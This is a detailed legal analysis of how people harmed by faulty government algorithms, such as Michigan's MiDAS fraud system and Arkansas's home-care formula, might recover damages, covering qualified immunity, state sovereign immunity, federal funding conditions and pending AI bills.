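These rules work best when a person clearly committed the harmful act. In Hart v. Hillsdale County (2020), police twice arrested a man over a duty to register as a sex offender that he no longer had. According to the Sixth Circuit, he spent a night in jail after the first arrest and 19 months in prison after the second. The court refused the officials qualified immunity on most of his claims, but on the defamation claim it protected those who had allegedly played no part in publishing his registry data, according to *Hart v. Hillsdale County* (2020), a case summary from the Mitchell Hamline law school.

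Agency teams, contractors and the employers who reported wages all shaped MiDAS's findings. One director launched the system and another inherited it. Singleton's unit dealt with people who owed money but did not decide whether they had committed fraud, while the people who designed the rules never saw the individual cases. Each could truthfully say that some essential part of the decision belonged to someone else. (Whether the companies can be liable is a separate question.)

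Machine learning would make this harder. Somebody at the agency chose the rule that "I needed the money" meant fraud, but a trained model might stop a woman's payments because of a pattern in old case records that nobody selected or noticed. The human acts left to examine would be choosing the model, setting its threshold, deciding what happens after a high score, and responding to complaints.

### Whether approving the system is enough

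One strong reply is that putting a system into use without human review is itself a personal act. Section 1983 covers a person who "causes" another to lose a right, and a director who approves a rule for 50,000 cases acts more deliberately than a caseworker who misreads one file. In Dodds v. Richardson (2010), the Tenth Circuit held that an Oklahoma sheriff could be personally liable for maintaining a policy that kept people in jail when they were ready to post bail, even though his deputies had refused the bail. The district court reasoned similarly when it relied on Moffett-Massey's name on the forms.

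An official's approval of a procedure satisfies the condition about personal conduct, but the procedure must also violate a clearly established right. No Supreme Court decision holds that due process requires a person to review every automated decision. The plaintiffs in Cahoo cited state and federal laws requiring agency staff to examine claims, but proving a breach of those laws would not have been enough. Under Davis v. Scherer (1984), an official does not lose qualified immunity on a constitutional claim merely by violating another statute or regulation. A plaintiff has a stronger argument if the director approved a process that stopped payments before notice, because that is unlawful whether a clerk or a computer carries it out.

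Liability also depends on what the official knew, which gives officials a reason to avoid measuring errors. A director can be liable for ignoring staff warnings, but there is much less evidence of her knowledge if she never measures the error rate. The rule on abandoned duties does not solve this problem, because it requires "actual knowledge" of the breakdown.

### Whether new technology makes the law less clear

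In principle, the novelty of an automated system does not by itself give officials immunity. Hope v. Pelzer (2002), a case about Alabama guards who handcuffed a prisoner to a hitching post, established that officials can have fair warning even in a new factual situation. Both Cahoo panels treated the computer as irrelevant. Judge Clay refused to let new technology excuse a familiar kind of violation. Judge Sutton wrote, "Technology has nothing to do with it", because he would have ruled the same way if employees had done every step by hand.

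The old right to notice is therefore enough when software does what an agency could not lawfully do on paper. The difficulty comes from procedures that software makes practical. Few agencies could have searched six years of records and followed up every mismatch by hand, so there were few earlier cases to cite. Software also changes faster than courts decide cases, and judges who skip the constitutional question set no precedent for the next plaintiff. Clay was right to warn about evasion, but his opinion does not prevent this more gradual form of it.

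### Judges who rely on AI

Judges have far stronger protection. They are absolutely immune from damages for judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly lacked jurisdiction. On 12 August 2026, in Phillips v. Parlade, Judge Gloria Navarro of the federal court in Nevada applied that rule and dismissed a suit against a state judge who had allegedly relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling, according to the legal scholar Eugene Volokh in the magazine Reason. The plaintiff argued that a decision made without human thought could not be a judicial act. But issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and this one concerned a case pending before the state judge. Volokh noted that a litigant could still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint.

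The decision does not bind other courts, but it follows from existing law. In Stump v. Sparkman (1978), the Supreme Court held that a judge who had approved the sterilization of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing was immune from damages. Immunity depends on the kind of act, regardless of how carefully the judge considered it.

Butz v. Economou (1978) extended absolute immunity to agency officials who do the work of judges. A hearing officer who copies an AI system's answer into a benefits decision would probably have this immunity, even though the officer is supposed to catch the system's errors. The director who approved the screening software has only qualified immunity, and so may be less protected from a lawsuit.

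### Officials and conditions on federal money

Congress could try to avoid these problems by adding a rule about automated decisions to a benefits program and letting people sue officials who break it. The Supreme Court's *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026) makes this much harder for programs that work by attaching conditions to federal money.

Damon Landor, a Rastafarian prisoner, had not cut his hair for nearly twenty years. A federal statute protects religious practice in prisons that take federal money, and he carried a copy of an appeals court decision applying it to Rastafarians' hair. According to Landor, officers threw the decision in the trash and shaved his head. He sued them personally for damages.

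Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, held that the suit could not proceed. He reasoned that Congress's power to spend money does not let it regulate people directly, so a funding condition works like a contract, and only those who knowingly agreed to liability can owe damages under it. The prison system had accepted the money, but its officers had made no agreement with the federal government. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied for the three dissenters that Congress had passed a law, not offered a contract. Qualified immunity was not what blocked Landor's suit, since the law was very clear to the officers.

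The National Governors Association's *2025-2026 U.S. Supreme Court Term* describes the holding as one about this religious-freedom statute. Emily McConnell argues in *The Conditions of Federal Funding After Landor* that the reasoning applies much more broadly. She is right, because Gorsuch stated the rule for funding statutes in general. If Congress made human review a condition of Medicaid money, a state benefits director who ignored the condition could owe damages under that statute only after agreeing to that liability. Gorsuch acknowledged that Congress could instead require officers to sign their own agreements, or require states that take the money to create a right to sue under state law.

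*Landor*, like *Medina*, does not affect the claimant's due process claim. Damages under Section 1983 for breach of a funding statute are less certain, because officials can now argue that they never consented to pay them.

### The claimant's case

The claimant has a stronger case than the four plaintiffs in Cahoo because she lost a benefit she was still receiving, without notice or a hearing. Her facts are close to those in Goldberg, and Sutton wrote that if MiDAS had taken benefits without any process, "we would rule the same way again". Her claim over the tax refund is weaker if the state sent her a notice and gave her time to appeal before seizing it.

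The claimant must still sue the right official. If the director approved a setting that stops payments before sending notice, the director personally chose the unlawful procedure, and the claimant has a strong case. If the director approved only the purchase, and the setting was a contractor's default, she needs evidence that the director learned payments were being stopped before notice and let this continue. The caseworker who answered her calls is probably not liable.

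If she wins, the official could owe her the value of the missed payments and compensation for the eviction, provided she proves that a fair procedure would have prevented those losses. A jury could add punitive damages for reckless indifference to her rights. She should include the claim for an injunction in the same suit, because officials can appeal over qualified immunity before trial, as they did twice in Cahoo.

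A claimant should also see a lawyer before filing for bankruptcy. Cahoo had listed her debt to the agency in her bankruptcy papers but not her potential claim against it. The district court ruled that the claim belonged to her bankruptcy estate, and that she would lose it unless the trustee gave it back before trial.

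## Congress's power to expose states to damages suits

No existing federal statute lets the claimant recover her $8,000 from the state for a denial of due process, but Congress could pass one. It can remove states' immunity to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, obtain a state's consent to be sued in return for federal money, or use one of the few powers over which the states gave up their immunity when they joined the Union. The federal government can also bring its own suit against a state.

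### Abrogation under the Fourteenth Amendment

In Fitzpatrick v. Bitzer (1976), the Supreme Court held that male employees of Connecticut could recover lost retirement benefits from the state treasury under Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, which Congress had extended to the states in 1972. Connecticut had let women in state jobs retire at 50 after 25 years of service but made men wait until 55. The Court relied on Section 5 of the Fourteenth Amendment, under which Congress can pass laws to enforce the rest of it.

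Congress must use plain words in a statute to expose states to damages suits. In Atascadero State Hospital v. Scanlon (1985), a man with diabetes and sight in one eye claimed that a California state hospital had refused to hire him because of his disabilities. The statute allowed suits against "any recipient of Federal assistance", which included the hospital. The Court still held, by five votes to four, that the suit was barred, because general words that include a state do not remove its immunity.

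The claimant's main obstacle is the rule that Congress must be clear when it exposes states to damages suits. Congress could have exposed them through Section 1983, because that statute enforces the Fourteenth Amendment, but the Supreme Court held in Quern v. Jordan (1979) that the statute does not do so clearly enough. Congress could change that with a short amendment.

### What Congress has to prove

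A clear statute can still fail if it goes too far beyond what the Fourteenth Amendment forbids. City of Boerne v. Flores (1997) requires "congruence and proportionality" between the constitutional injury and the remedy. Courts first identify the right Congress is protecting, then look for evidence that states have violated it and ask whether the statute is reasonably matched to those violations.

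Patricia Garrett, a nurse at an Alabama state university hospital, lost her position as a director after treatment for breast cancer. She sued under the employment provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The Court ruled against her 5–4 in Board of Trustees of the University of Alabama v. Garrett (2001). The Constitution allows a state to treat disabled employees differently for any rational reason, so few refusals to accommodate them are unconstitutional. The majority found only about half a dozen relevant examples involving states and refused to count those involving cities and counties. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, listed hundreds of examples and complained that the majority was treating Congress like a lower court.

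Two years later, in Nevada Department of Human Resources v. Hibbs (2003), the Court upheld a state employee's right to damages under the federal family leave law. Nevada had dismissed William Hibbs after he took leave to care for his injured wife. States need a strong justification for treating men and women differently, so it was easier for Congress to show a pattern of violations. Part of the evidence was that fifteen states offered women up to a year of extended maternity leave, while only four offered men the same.

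Tennessee v. Lane (2004) concerned a different part of the ADA. George Lane, who used a wheelchair, had to crawl up two flights of stairs to reach a county courtroom. The Court allowed his claim 5–4, but limited its ruling to cases about access to courts, which the Constitution strongly protects. The majority accepted evidence about local governments, which the Court had refused to consider in Garrett. That difference supports Justice Antonin Scalia's criticism, in his dissent, that the congruence test is "flabby."

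Scalia then wrote for a unanimous Court in United States v. Georgia (2006), which offers a safer basis for a statute about software. Tony Goodman, a paraplegic prisoner, alleged that Georgia kept him for more than 23 hours a day in a cell too narrow to turn his wheelchair. The Court held that the ADA validly removed immunity for any conduct that actually violated the Fourteenth Amendment. Congress needs a record of past violations only when it wants to forbid conduct the Constitution allows.

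Allen v. Cooper (2020) shows how a broad statute fails. Frederick Allen spent more than a decade filming the recovery of Blackbeard's ship off North Carolina, and the state posted some of his videos online without permission. A 1990 statute made states liable for copyright infringement in the same way as private parties. All nine justices agreed that it did not bind North Carolina. Justice Elena Kagan explained, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that infringement violates due process only if it is intentional and state law provides no adequate remedy. A federal official who testified that the larger problem was "honest mistakes" had spent a year looking for examples of infringement by states and found a dozen, only two of which appeared intentional.

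Kagan left Congress free to try again with a narrower law, and SCOTUSblog notes that Congress now knows the rules, which it did not in 1990. A plaintiff might also sue under the existing copyright statute when the infringement itself violates the Constitution, as Goodman did under the ADA. Justia Verdict's *Supreme Court Gives States the Green Light to Infringe Copyrights* (2020) calls this as-applied option "neglected".

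### Careless errors

Most software errors resemble the honest mistakes in Allen. The programmers who spread a worker's wages over 13 weeks in MiDAS were not trying to harm people of a particular race or sex. Under Washington v. Davis (1976), racially unequal results violate the Equal Protection Clause only if the state intended to discriminate. Most software errors therefore fall outside the equal protection route that succeeded in Fitzpatrick and Hibbs.

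Due process does not cover ordinary carelessness. In Daniels v. Williams (1986), a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had left on the jail stairs. The Court held that a negligent act does not "deprive" anyone of liberty or property under the Due Process Clause. If Congress made states pay for every careless error in a benefits program, it would be punishing much conduct that the Constitution permits.

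But a careless error can lead to a real due process violation. Laverne Logan filed a discrimination complaint against his employer in Illinois, where a state commission had 120 days to hold a conference on it. The commission scheduled the conference five days late, apparently by mistake, and Illinois law then extinguished his claim. The Court held in Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co. (1982) that Illinois had denied him due process. Although the scheduling error was careless, the state had chosen the rule that ended Logan's claim when the commission missed its deadline.

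Similarly, in a benefits program, the error in the claimant's score may have been an accident, while someone chose to stop payments before giving notice. A state would have a weak argument that letting her seek compensation afterwards is enough. Logan held that a later lawsuit does not cure a defect in an established procedure, and a program that applies one rule to every file is an established procedure. The state could cite Hudson v. Palmer (1984), in which a guard had allegedly destroyed a prisoner's property, but the Court held there that a later remedy can be enough when an employee acts without authority, because the state cannot plan for it.

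The due process argument does not help someone who received proper notice and a hearing but lost because the hearing officer repeated the computer's mistake, unless the formula was as arbitrary as Idaho's.

### Consent in return for federal money

Congress responded to Atascadero in 1986 by enacting 42 U.S.C. § 2000d-7, under which a state "shall not be immune" from suits in federal court for discrimination in federally funded programs. It covers several laws, including Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race, color and national origin) and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act (disability). Federal appeals courts treat a state agency that takes federal money as having agreed to these suits. The courts do not require a record of constitutional violations, because the state could have refused the money.

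If a state department takes federal money for one program, the condition attached to it generally covers all the department's operations, but not the whole state government. Almost every state benefits agency takes federal money, so a person with a valid discrimination claim can sue the agency itself for damages, without having to find a responsible official or overcome qualified immunity. The ruling in Landor that officers had not agreed to liability does not protect the agency, because the agency accepted the money.

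The claim must still be about discrimination. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's decision to offer its driver's license test only in English. She relied on disparate-impact rules, federal regulations under Title VI that banned practices with a discriminatory effect. The Court held 5–4 that private people can sue only for intentional discrimination, which is all that Title VI itself forbids.

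Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags Black claimants twice as often as white claimants because it relies on postal codes. For a Title VI claim, the Black claimants would need evidence beyond these figures that officials chose or kept the model because of its racial effect. Under Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), knowing about an unequal effect is not the same as intending it, so a court would probably find no intent if an official noticed the disparity and kept the model because it saved money.

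Disability claims are more promising. Under Alexander v. Choate (1985), Section 504 requires a federally funded program to give disabled people "meaningful access" to its benefits. A paralyzed man may be unable to complete an online identity check that requires applicants to turn their heads toward a camera. Most appeals courts allow damages without proof of hostility toward disabled people if the agency was deliberately indifferent, for example because it knew about the barrier and offered no alternative.

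The damages available under these funding statutes are also limited. Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind, sued a physical therapy provider that had refused her an interpreter. In Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller (2022), the Court held 6–3 that plaintiffs cannot recover for emotional distress under these statutes. The majority compared the funding conditions to a contract and reasoned that a recipient would not expect to pay for distress when it accepted the money. The Court had ruled out punitive damages for a similar reason in Barnes v. Gorman (2002).

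The claimant could use this route only if discrimination caused her loss. If she had evidence that the system excluded her because of a disability, she could seek the missed payments and probably the financial cost of the eviction, but not compensation for the fear and humiliation of losing her home.

### The federal disparate-impact rules

After Sandoval, federal agencies could still enforce the disparate-impact rules themselves. An agency could investigate a state's scoring model and threaten the state's funding without proving intent to discriminate. That was useful against software, which often produces unequal results that nobody planned.

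The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules on 10 December 2025, following an executive order that April. It said it would no longer pursue such cases against recipients of its funds. The Department of Commerce (2026) made the same change in April 2026, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did so in June. The Labor Department's change took effect on 2 July, according to National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). HHS, the federal health department, announced its own rule on 23 July. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar change at the Education Department.

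The Labor and HHS changes matter most for benefits software, because those departments help fund state unemployment offices and Medicaid. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, and it left its Section 504 rules in place. The law firm Nelson Mullins points out that HHS and the Education Department made their changes without the usual public comment period, which gives opponents a possible ground for challenging them.

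The Justice Department argues that Title VI never authorized disparate-impact rules and that the rules push recipients to make decisions by race to avoid liability. Its reading of the statute has support in Sandoval, although the Court assumed without deciding that the rules were valid. The department's appeal to the statute's original meaning is less convincing because, by its own account, the government issued the first such rule in December 1964, five months after Title VI became law. Either way, private plaintiffs have been unable to bring this claim since 2001, and the change takes away the federal investigation that might have helped them instead.

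### Powers over which the states gave up immunity

One of these is Congress's power over bankruptcy. In Central Virginia Community College v. Katz (2006), a bookseller had paid money to Virginia's state colleges while it was insolvent. The official handling its bankruptcy could sue to recover the money for its creditors. Someone whose wages a state agency garnished shortly before she filed for bankruptcy can sometimes recover those wages too, whether or not software identified the debt.

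Kagan's opinion in Allen treated Katz as "a good-for-one-clause-only holding". That description stopped being accurate about a year later, when five justices in PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey (2021) let a pipeline company with federal approval take state-owned land. They reasoned that the federal power to take land for public use was "complete in itself" and had never depended on a state's consent.

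Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety (2022) applied the same reasoning to the military. Le Roy Torres, a state trooper and Army reservist, returned from Iraq with damaged lungs and alleged that Texas had refused him a suitable job. Five justices let him sue for damages under a federal statute that protects returning service members. If a state's promotion software marks an employee down for absences on military duty, she may likewise be able to make the state pay for the lost promotion.

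Congress regulates most software through its commerce power, but Seminole Tribe and Alden still prevent it from using that power to remove state immunity. The Court might expand the set of powers that let Congress remove immunity, but it would have to overrule or sharply limit both decisions to include the commerce power.

### Suits by the United States

Some statutes let the United States sue a state and recover money for the people harmed. The Court pointed out in Garrett that the United States could still sue Alabama for damages under the employment provisions, even though Garrett herself could not.

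A case like the claimant's is harder for the federal government to bring. The Third Circuit held in United States v. City of Philadelphia (1980) that the government has no general authority to sue whenever a state or city violates someone's due process rights. Congress has to grant that authority subject by subject. In 1994 it authorized suits over patterns of police misconduct, but only for court orders, not damages. Congress could pass a similar law for benefits software and add damages. Whether the government enforced it would depend on each administration's priorities, as the repeal of the disparate-impact rules shows.

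### A damages statute for faulty algorithms

If Congress wanted to let anyone harmed by a faulty government algorithm sue for damages, the statute's wording would determine whether a claimant could recover from her state.

| Version of the statute | Could she get damages from the state? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful error, under the commerce power | No | Seminole Tribe and Alden |
| Any harmful error, with immunity expressly removed under Section 5 | Almost certainly not | Covers careless errors, like the statute in Allen |
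| Loss of property through an automated decision without due process, with immunity expressly removed | Yes | Actual violations, as in United States v. Georgia |
| No human review before a cut-off, with immunity expressly removed under Section 5 | Uncertain | Needs a strong record, because due process may not require human review |
| Any harmful error in a funded program, with consent to damages as a condition of the money | Probably yes, if her state takes the money | Consent |

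The first version would still apply to cities, counties and private companies, and a court could order state officials to obey it from then on.

The due process version would help the claimant greatly even though it adds no new right, because she would no longer have to show that a particular official was responsible or that earlier cases had clearly settled the question. The plaintiffs in Cahoo lost on those two points.

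For the human-review version, Congress would have to collect evidence of unconstitutional conduct by states, beyond evidence of bad software. The fraud findings that Michigan overturned show mistakes rather than constitutional violations. Congress would also need the notices, proof that people did not receive them, and evidence that state law left them without an adequate remedy. The 2016 ruling against Idaho's budget formula is better evidence because a court found a due process violation. The Houston teachers' case and the Detroit arrests would count for less because a school district and a city police force were responsible, not a state.

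A condition on federal funding is the most practical way for Congress to allow damages suits over careless errors. The condition would have to mention damages expressly. In Sossamon v. Texas (2011), the Court held that a state did not agree to pay damages by accepting money under a statute that allowed "appropriate relief." The condition must also relate to the program and leave the state a real choice. In National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius (2012), the Court would not let Congress threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money for refusing to expand the program. A condition attached to new grants for benefits software would be much safer, though a state could avoid it by paying for the software itself.

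### Two current bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, which Representative Yvette Clarke introduced in Congress that December, appears at first to help people in the claimant's position. It covers a range of decisions, including those about government benefits, fraud prevention and penalties. It bans algorithms that discriminate, including through unjustified disparate impact, and lets individuals sue for three times their damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

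The September 2025 draft would probably not cover a state benefits agency. It defines a deployer as "any person that uses a covered algorithm for a commercial act", meaning an act done for money or something else of value. An agency that pays out benefits is not selling anything, and courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include a government. A company that builds the software is more likely to be covered, because the definition of a developer expressly includes people who design algorithms "for use by a government entity".

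Neither the bill's definitions nor its enforcement provisions remove state immunity. Under Atascadero, that omission defeats a damages claim against a state, whatever the sponsors intended. Adding an explicit clause would solve only part of the problem. The bill protects traits such as income level and age, and the Constitution lets states distinguish between people on those grounds for any rational reason. A ban on unintended effects would therefore be hard to defend under Garrett. The procedure also seems designed for private defendants, since a plaintiff must first notify her state's attorney general, whose office would often defend the agency.

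U.S. Congress' *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025), which Representative Suzanne Bonamici introduced in the House in December 2025, deals with immunity directly but covers only employment. Its October draft would forbid employers, including state agencies, to rely exclusively on an automated system when they hire, fire or discipline someone. A qualified person would have to check the output independently, and the worker could dispute it and appeal to someone else. Workers could sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus an additional amount, normally $5,000 to $20,000 per violation.

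The draft treats a state's "receipt or use of Federal financial assistance" as a waiver of immunity from suits by workers in the funded program. The waiver covers "equitable, legal, or other relief". "Legal" relief ordinarily means damages, so this wording is clearer than that in Sossamon. The waiver also does not depend on proof of discrimination. A caseworker whom a state agency dismissed because of a faulty productivity score could probably sue the state for damages, but a claimant whose benefits the agency stopped could not.

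Congress could copy that clause into a bill about benefits, but it has not yet passed even the employment version. LegiScan lists both Clarke's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), and Bonamici's, the *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025), as pending in committee. A Senate version of Bonamici's bill, U.S. Congress' *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026), followed in June 2026. All three will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

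## Suits against states in state courts

A state can agree to be sued even if Congress has not acted. Under *Alden*, each state can decide whether people can sue it in its own courts, for which wrongs, by what deadline and for how much. The claimant's chance of recovering both her $8,000 and the cost of her eviction therefore depends heavily on where she lives.

### The usual terms of consent

Many state constitutions keep the state's immunity but let the legislature consent to suits, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Others give up the immunity but let the legislature restore parts of it. Most legislatures have passed a tort claims act, which allows suits over certain injuries, such as those from a state employee's careless driving, subject to conditions.

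Deadlines are often short. New York generally requires a person to file a tort claim, or notice of one, within 90 days. Michigan allows six months for injury or property damage. Both states send money claims to a Court of Claims, where a judge decides without a jury. Many states also cap awards, sometimes far below the loss.

Under many acts, states keep immunity for policy choices and can be sued only over how employees carry them out. This distinction can shield states from liability for the worst software errors. If a programmer types the wrong income limit into a benefits system, the mistake looks like poor execution, and the state may have to pay. If the agency deliberately chose to average workers' wages over a whole quarter, as Michigan did in MiDAS, it can call that a policy, even though the choice harmed far more people than a typing error would.

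### Arkansas

Arkansas's 1868 constitution let the legislature decide how people could sue the state. Under the 1874 constitution, still in force, Arkansas "shall never be made defendant in any of her courts." Alabama and West Virginia have similar clauses.

Matthew Andrews, who managed a bookstore at a public community college, sued for overtime under an Arkansas wage law that expressly allowed suits against the state. In *Board of Trustees of the University of Arkansas v. Andrews* (2018), the Arkansas Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Dan Kemp, that the legislature could not allow such suits because the state constitution says the state shall "never" be made a defendant in its own courts. The court overruled its decisions since 1996 that had accepted such laws. Justice Karen Baker objected in dissent that private employers would have to pay the minimum wage while the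 state could avoid it.

People with money claims must instead go to the Arkansas Claims Commission, which is not a court. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the commission handled 804 claims in fiscal 2017 and made an award in about half. Andrews's lawyer said the change replaced a neutral decision-maker with one on the state's side.

Arkansas courts can still order officials to stop illegal acts, which helped people in the ARChoices home-care program. In January 2017 Bradley Ledgerwood and six others sued the Department of Human Services over the program's first algorithm, Resource Utilization Groups. It used the answers to a 286-question assessment to put each person in one of 23 tiers, ranging from 6 to 81 hours of care a week, and nurses could not move anyone to a different tier. The plaintiffs said the switch to the algorithm had cut care for 47% of recipients and increased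 it for 43%. Their own hours had fallen by an average of 43%. Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours to 32. Another plaintiff, Louella Jones, testified that she had gone without food and sat in soiled clothes.

The plaintiffs argued that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had broken the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice of a new rule. The department's notice covered a pay rate and the merger of two programs but never mentioned the algorithm. Recipients were told in a letter that they would "continue to receive the same services." Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from reassessing the plaintiffs or cutting their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

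The opinion does not discuss immunity, though the defendant was a state agency. The plaintiffs sought an injunction and a declaration, and the Arkansas Supreme Court has said that immunity does not bar a suit that seeks only those remedies for an illegal act. A defendant must also raise the defense in the trial court to preserve it. Under *Pennhurst*, a federal court could not have heard the same claim because the claim relied on state law.

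The victory did not last. In May 2018 Griffen barred the algorithm until the department had properly adopted a rule allowing it. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's highest court reversed him 5–2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. By the time of the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the department had a new rule and the injunction was no longer in effect. The Act had required the department to announce its formula, but doing so did not ensure that the formula was a good one.

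The exception for illegal acts is also narrower than it looks. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Land v. BAS, LLC* (2025), the state had sold a company's land for unpaid taxes after mailing a warning to the address on the deed. Postal data showed delivery to a front desk or mailroom, though the address appeared to be a house. The court held that the state's notice satisfied due process, so immunity barred the suit. A federal court applying *Ex parte Young* would leave the merits for later, whereas an Arkansas plaintiff may have to establish a valid claim just to defeat immunity. Someone whose notice came back undelivered would have a better case, because under *Jones v. Flowers* (2006) a state that knows its notice has failed must take further reasonable steps if any are available.

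Some claims for money may also survive. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Garland County District Court v. Mercer* (2026), John Mercer sued to recover $25 monthly probation fees that he said state law did not permit. Justice Shawn Womack, in the lead opinion, let him proceed because another clause of the Arkansas constitution allows citizens to sue over "illegal exactions," money the government collects without legal authority. Womack also allowed a federal due process claim, reasoning that Arkansas could not hear comparable state claims while refusing federal ones. Two justices agreed on the federal claim for their own reasons, and three would have dismissed the whole case.

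Womack's reasoning on the federal claim is hard to reconcile with *Alden*, which allowed Maine to consent to some kinds of suits and not others. He relied on Haywood v. Drown (2009), but that case concerned damages suits against prison officers, not against a state. Womack also did not decide whether federal law lets Mercer sue this defendant, and Section 1983 does not allow suits against a state or its arms.

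### Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency

Michigan's highest court reached the opposite result in a case about MiDAS. Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014, the state unemployment agency accused him of fraud and told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 without a hearing. In September 2015 it admitted that he had been entitled to the benefits, and later returned the money.

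Teddy Broe did not protest in time because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using. The agency assessed more than $8,000 and seized his tax refunds in May 2015, then reversed itself that November.

Bauserman filed a class action in the Court of Claims on 9 September 2015, and Broe and Karl Williams joined later. They sued the agency itself for taking their property without the due process that Michigan's constitution guarantees.

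In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, the agency first argued that the plaintiffs had missed the six-month deadline to file. Bauserman had sued nine months after his fraud notices but less than three months after the state seized his refund. The Michigan Court of Appeals counted from the notices and dismissed the case. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court counted from the seizures, because a person has no claim for loss of property until the state takes it. Bauserman's and Broe's claims were therefore on time, but Williams's were still too late.

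The second dispute was whether anyone could recover damages under the state constitution. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices said yes. Justice Megan Cavanagh reasoned that a right nobody can enforce is only a hope, and that courts must enforce the constitution unless its text gives that job to someone else. The state can therefore owe damages for a constitutional violation, with two exceptions:

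- the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government;
- another branch has already provided an adequate remedy.

Neither exception applied. The agency said people could appeal its fraud findings, but Cavanagh wrote that an administrative appeal cannot decide constitutional questions or compensate someone for losses resulting from a seizure. She also declined to require proof of an official policy or custom, as *Monell* does for cities under Section 1983, so Michigan is responsible for its employees' violations even when those employees break its rules.

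Immunity was no defense, because the court had decided in *Smith v. Department of Public Health* (1987) that it does not protect Michigan from claims under the state constitution. That decision helped make it possible to recover damages from the state on such claims. Ray Will, one of the plaintiffs in *Smith*, later lost his federal claim in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police*, which ruled out damages from Michigan under Section 1983.

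Justice David Viviano, joined by Justice Brian Zahra, dissented. He argued that only the legislature can create a right to damages, because deciding when taxpayers must pay is a policy choice, while an injunction only stops an unlawful act. He also complained that a remedy would count as adequate only if it was the one the court would have chosen. Justice Elizabeth Clement also dissented, because nobody had asked the court to replace the test that Michigan's lower courts had been using, and she would have refused damages under that test.

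Cavanagh answered the objection about injunctions well by noting that courts routinely issue them to enforce constitutional rights whose text mentions no remedy. Viviano's objection about adequacy is stronger. Cavanagh wrote that a substitute must protect the right at least as well as a lawsuit would, but Justice Elizabeth Welch, whose vote she needed, wrote separately that a substitute need not make a plaintiff whole in every case. The legislature might therefore be able to replace these suits with a modest compensation scheme, though it is unclear how modest.

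The parties settled before trial. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the Court of Claims approved $20 million for about 3,000 people in late January 2024. That is roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees, on top of the earlier refunds. About 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, so the settlement left most of them out, probably in part because of the six-month deadline.

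### Why the state suit succeeded

The federal plaintiffs in *Cahoo* lost because they had to sue officials personally. Bauserman sued the agency, so it did not matter which employee had designed which part of MiDAS, and a government body cannot claim qualified immunity.

The delay between the accusation and the collection allowed the claims in *Bauserman* to proceed, but it weakened the plaintiffs' case in *Cahoo*, where the majority counted those months as time to appeal.

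Still, the comparison makes the state suit look a little stronger than it was, because the Michigan justices had to assume that the complaint was true, while the federal judges in 2023 were reviewing evidence. No court decided after a trial that MiDAS violated Michigan's constitution.

The number of states that allow such claims is not settled. Cavanagh cited an Iowa decision, *Godfrey v. State* (2017), that described the country's courts as "nearly equally divided." But Iowa's highest court overruled *Godfrey* in 2023, so that rough estimate is out of date. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, part of a 50-state survey, lists damages as available in that state.

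Weeks before *Bauserman*, the U.S. Supreme Court had moved in the opposite direction by nearly ending judge-made damages claims under the federal Constitution, as the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains. Michigan's court did not have to follow that decision because it was interpreting the state's own constitution.

A legislature can also waive immunity by statute. New Mexico's Civil Rights Act (2021) does this and lets people sue public bodies, including the state, for violating the state's bill of rights. It caps recovery at $2 million, adjusted for inflation.

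### When the deadline starts if nobody knows about the software

The rule from *Bauserman* works fairly well when the state takes something. A man whose tax refund disappears knows he has lost money, even if he doesn't know that a computer flagged him for wrongdoing. But he may not know that he has a legal claim. The Michigan Supreme Court acknowledged that Broe's deadline to appeal within the agency passed before he could have known he had a claim.

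The rule works badly when people can't tell they have been harmed. Suppose a scoring system moves a disabled woman down a waiting list for home care. She loses no payments and gets no letter, so she assumes the list is long. If she learns about the score from a newspaper two years later, a six-month period that began with the ranking will already have expired.

In some states, the time limit for certain claims starts to run only when a person knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause. That rule would help her, but a state could reply that anyone waiting so long should have asked why. In the 2019 *Bauserman* decision, Chief Justice Bridget McCormack questioned more broadly whether strict notice rules should apply to constitutional claims at all, in a passage the Michigan Court of Appeals later quoted.

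States defend short deadlines by arguing that they need to investigate while the evidence is fresh. Automated decisions strengthen that argument in one respect, because an agency may overwrite the version of the software that made the decision. But the agency controls the records and what it tells people. The fairest rule would start the period when the agency discloses the decision and the reasons for it, so that an agency that wanted an early deadline would have to send a proper notice.

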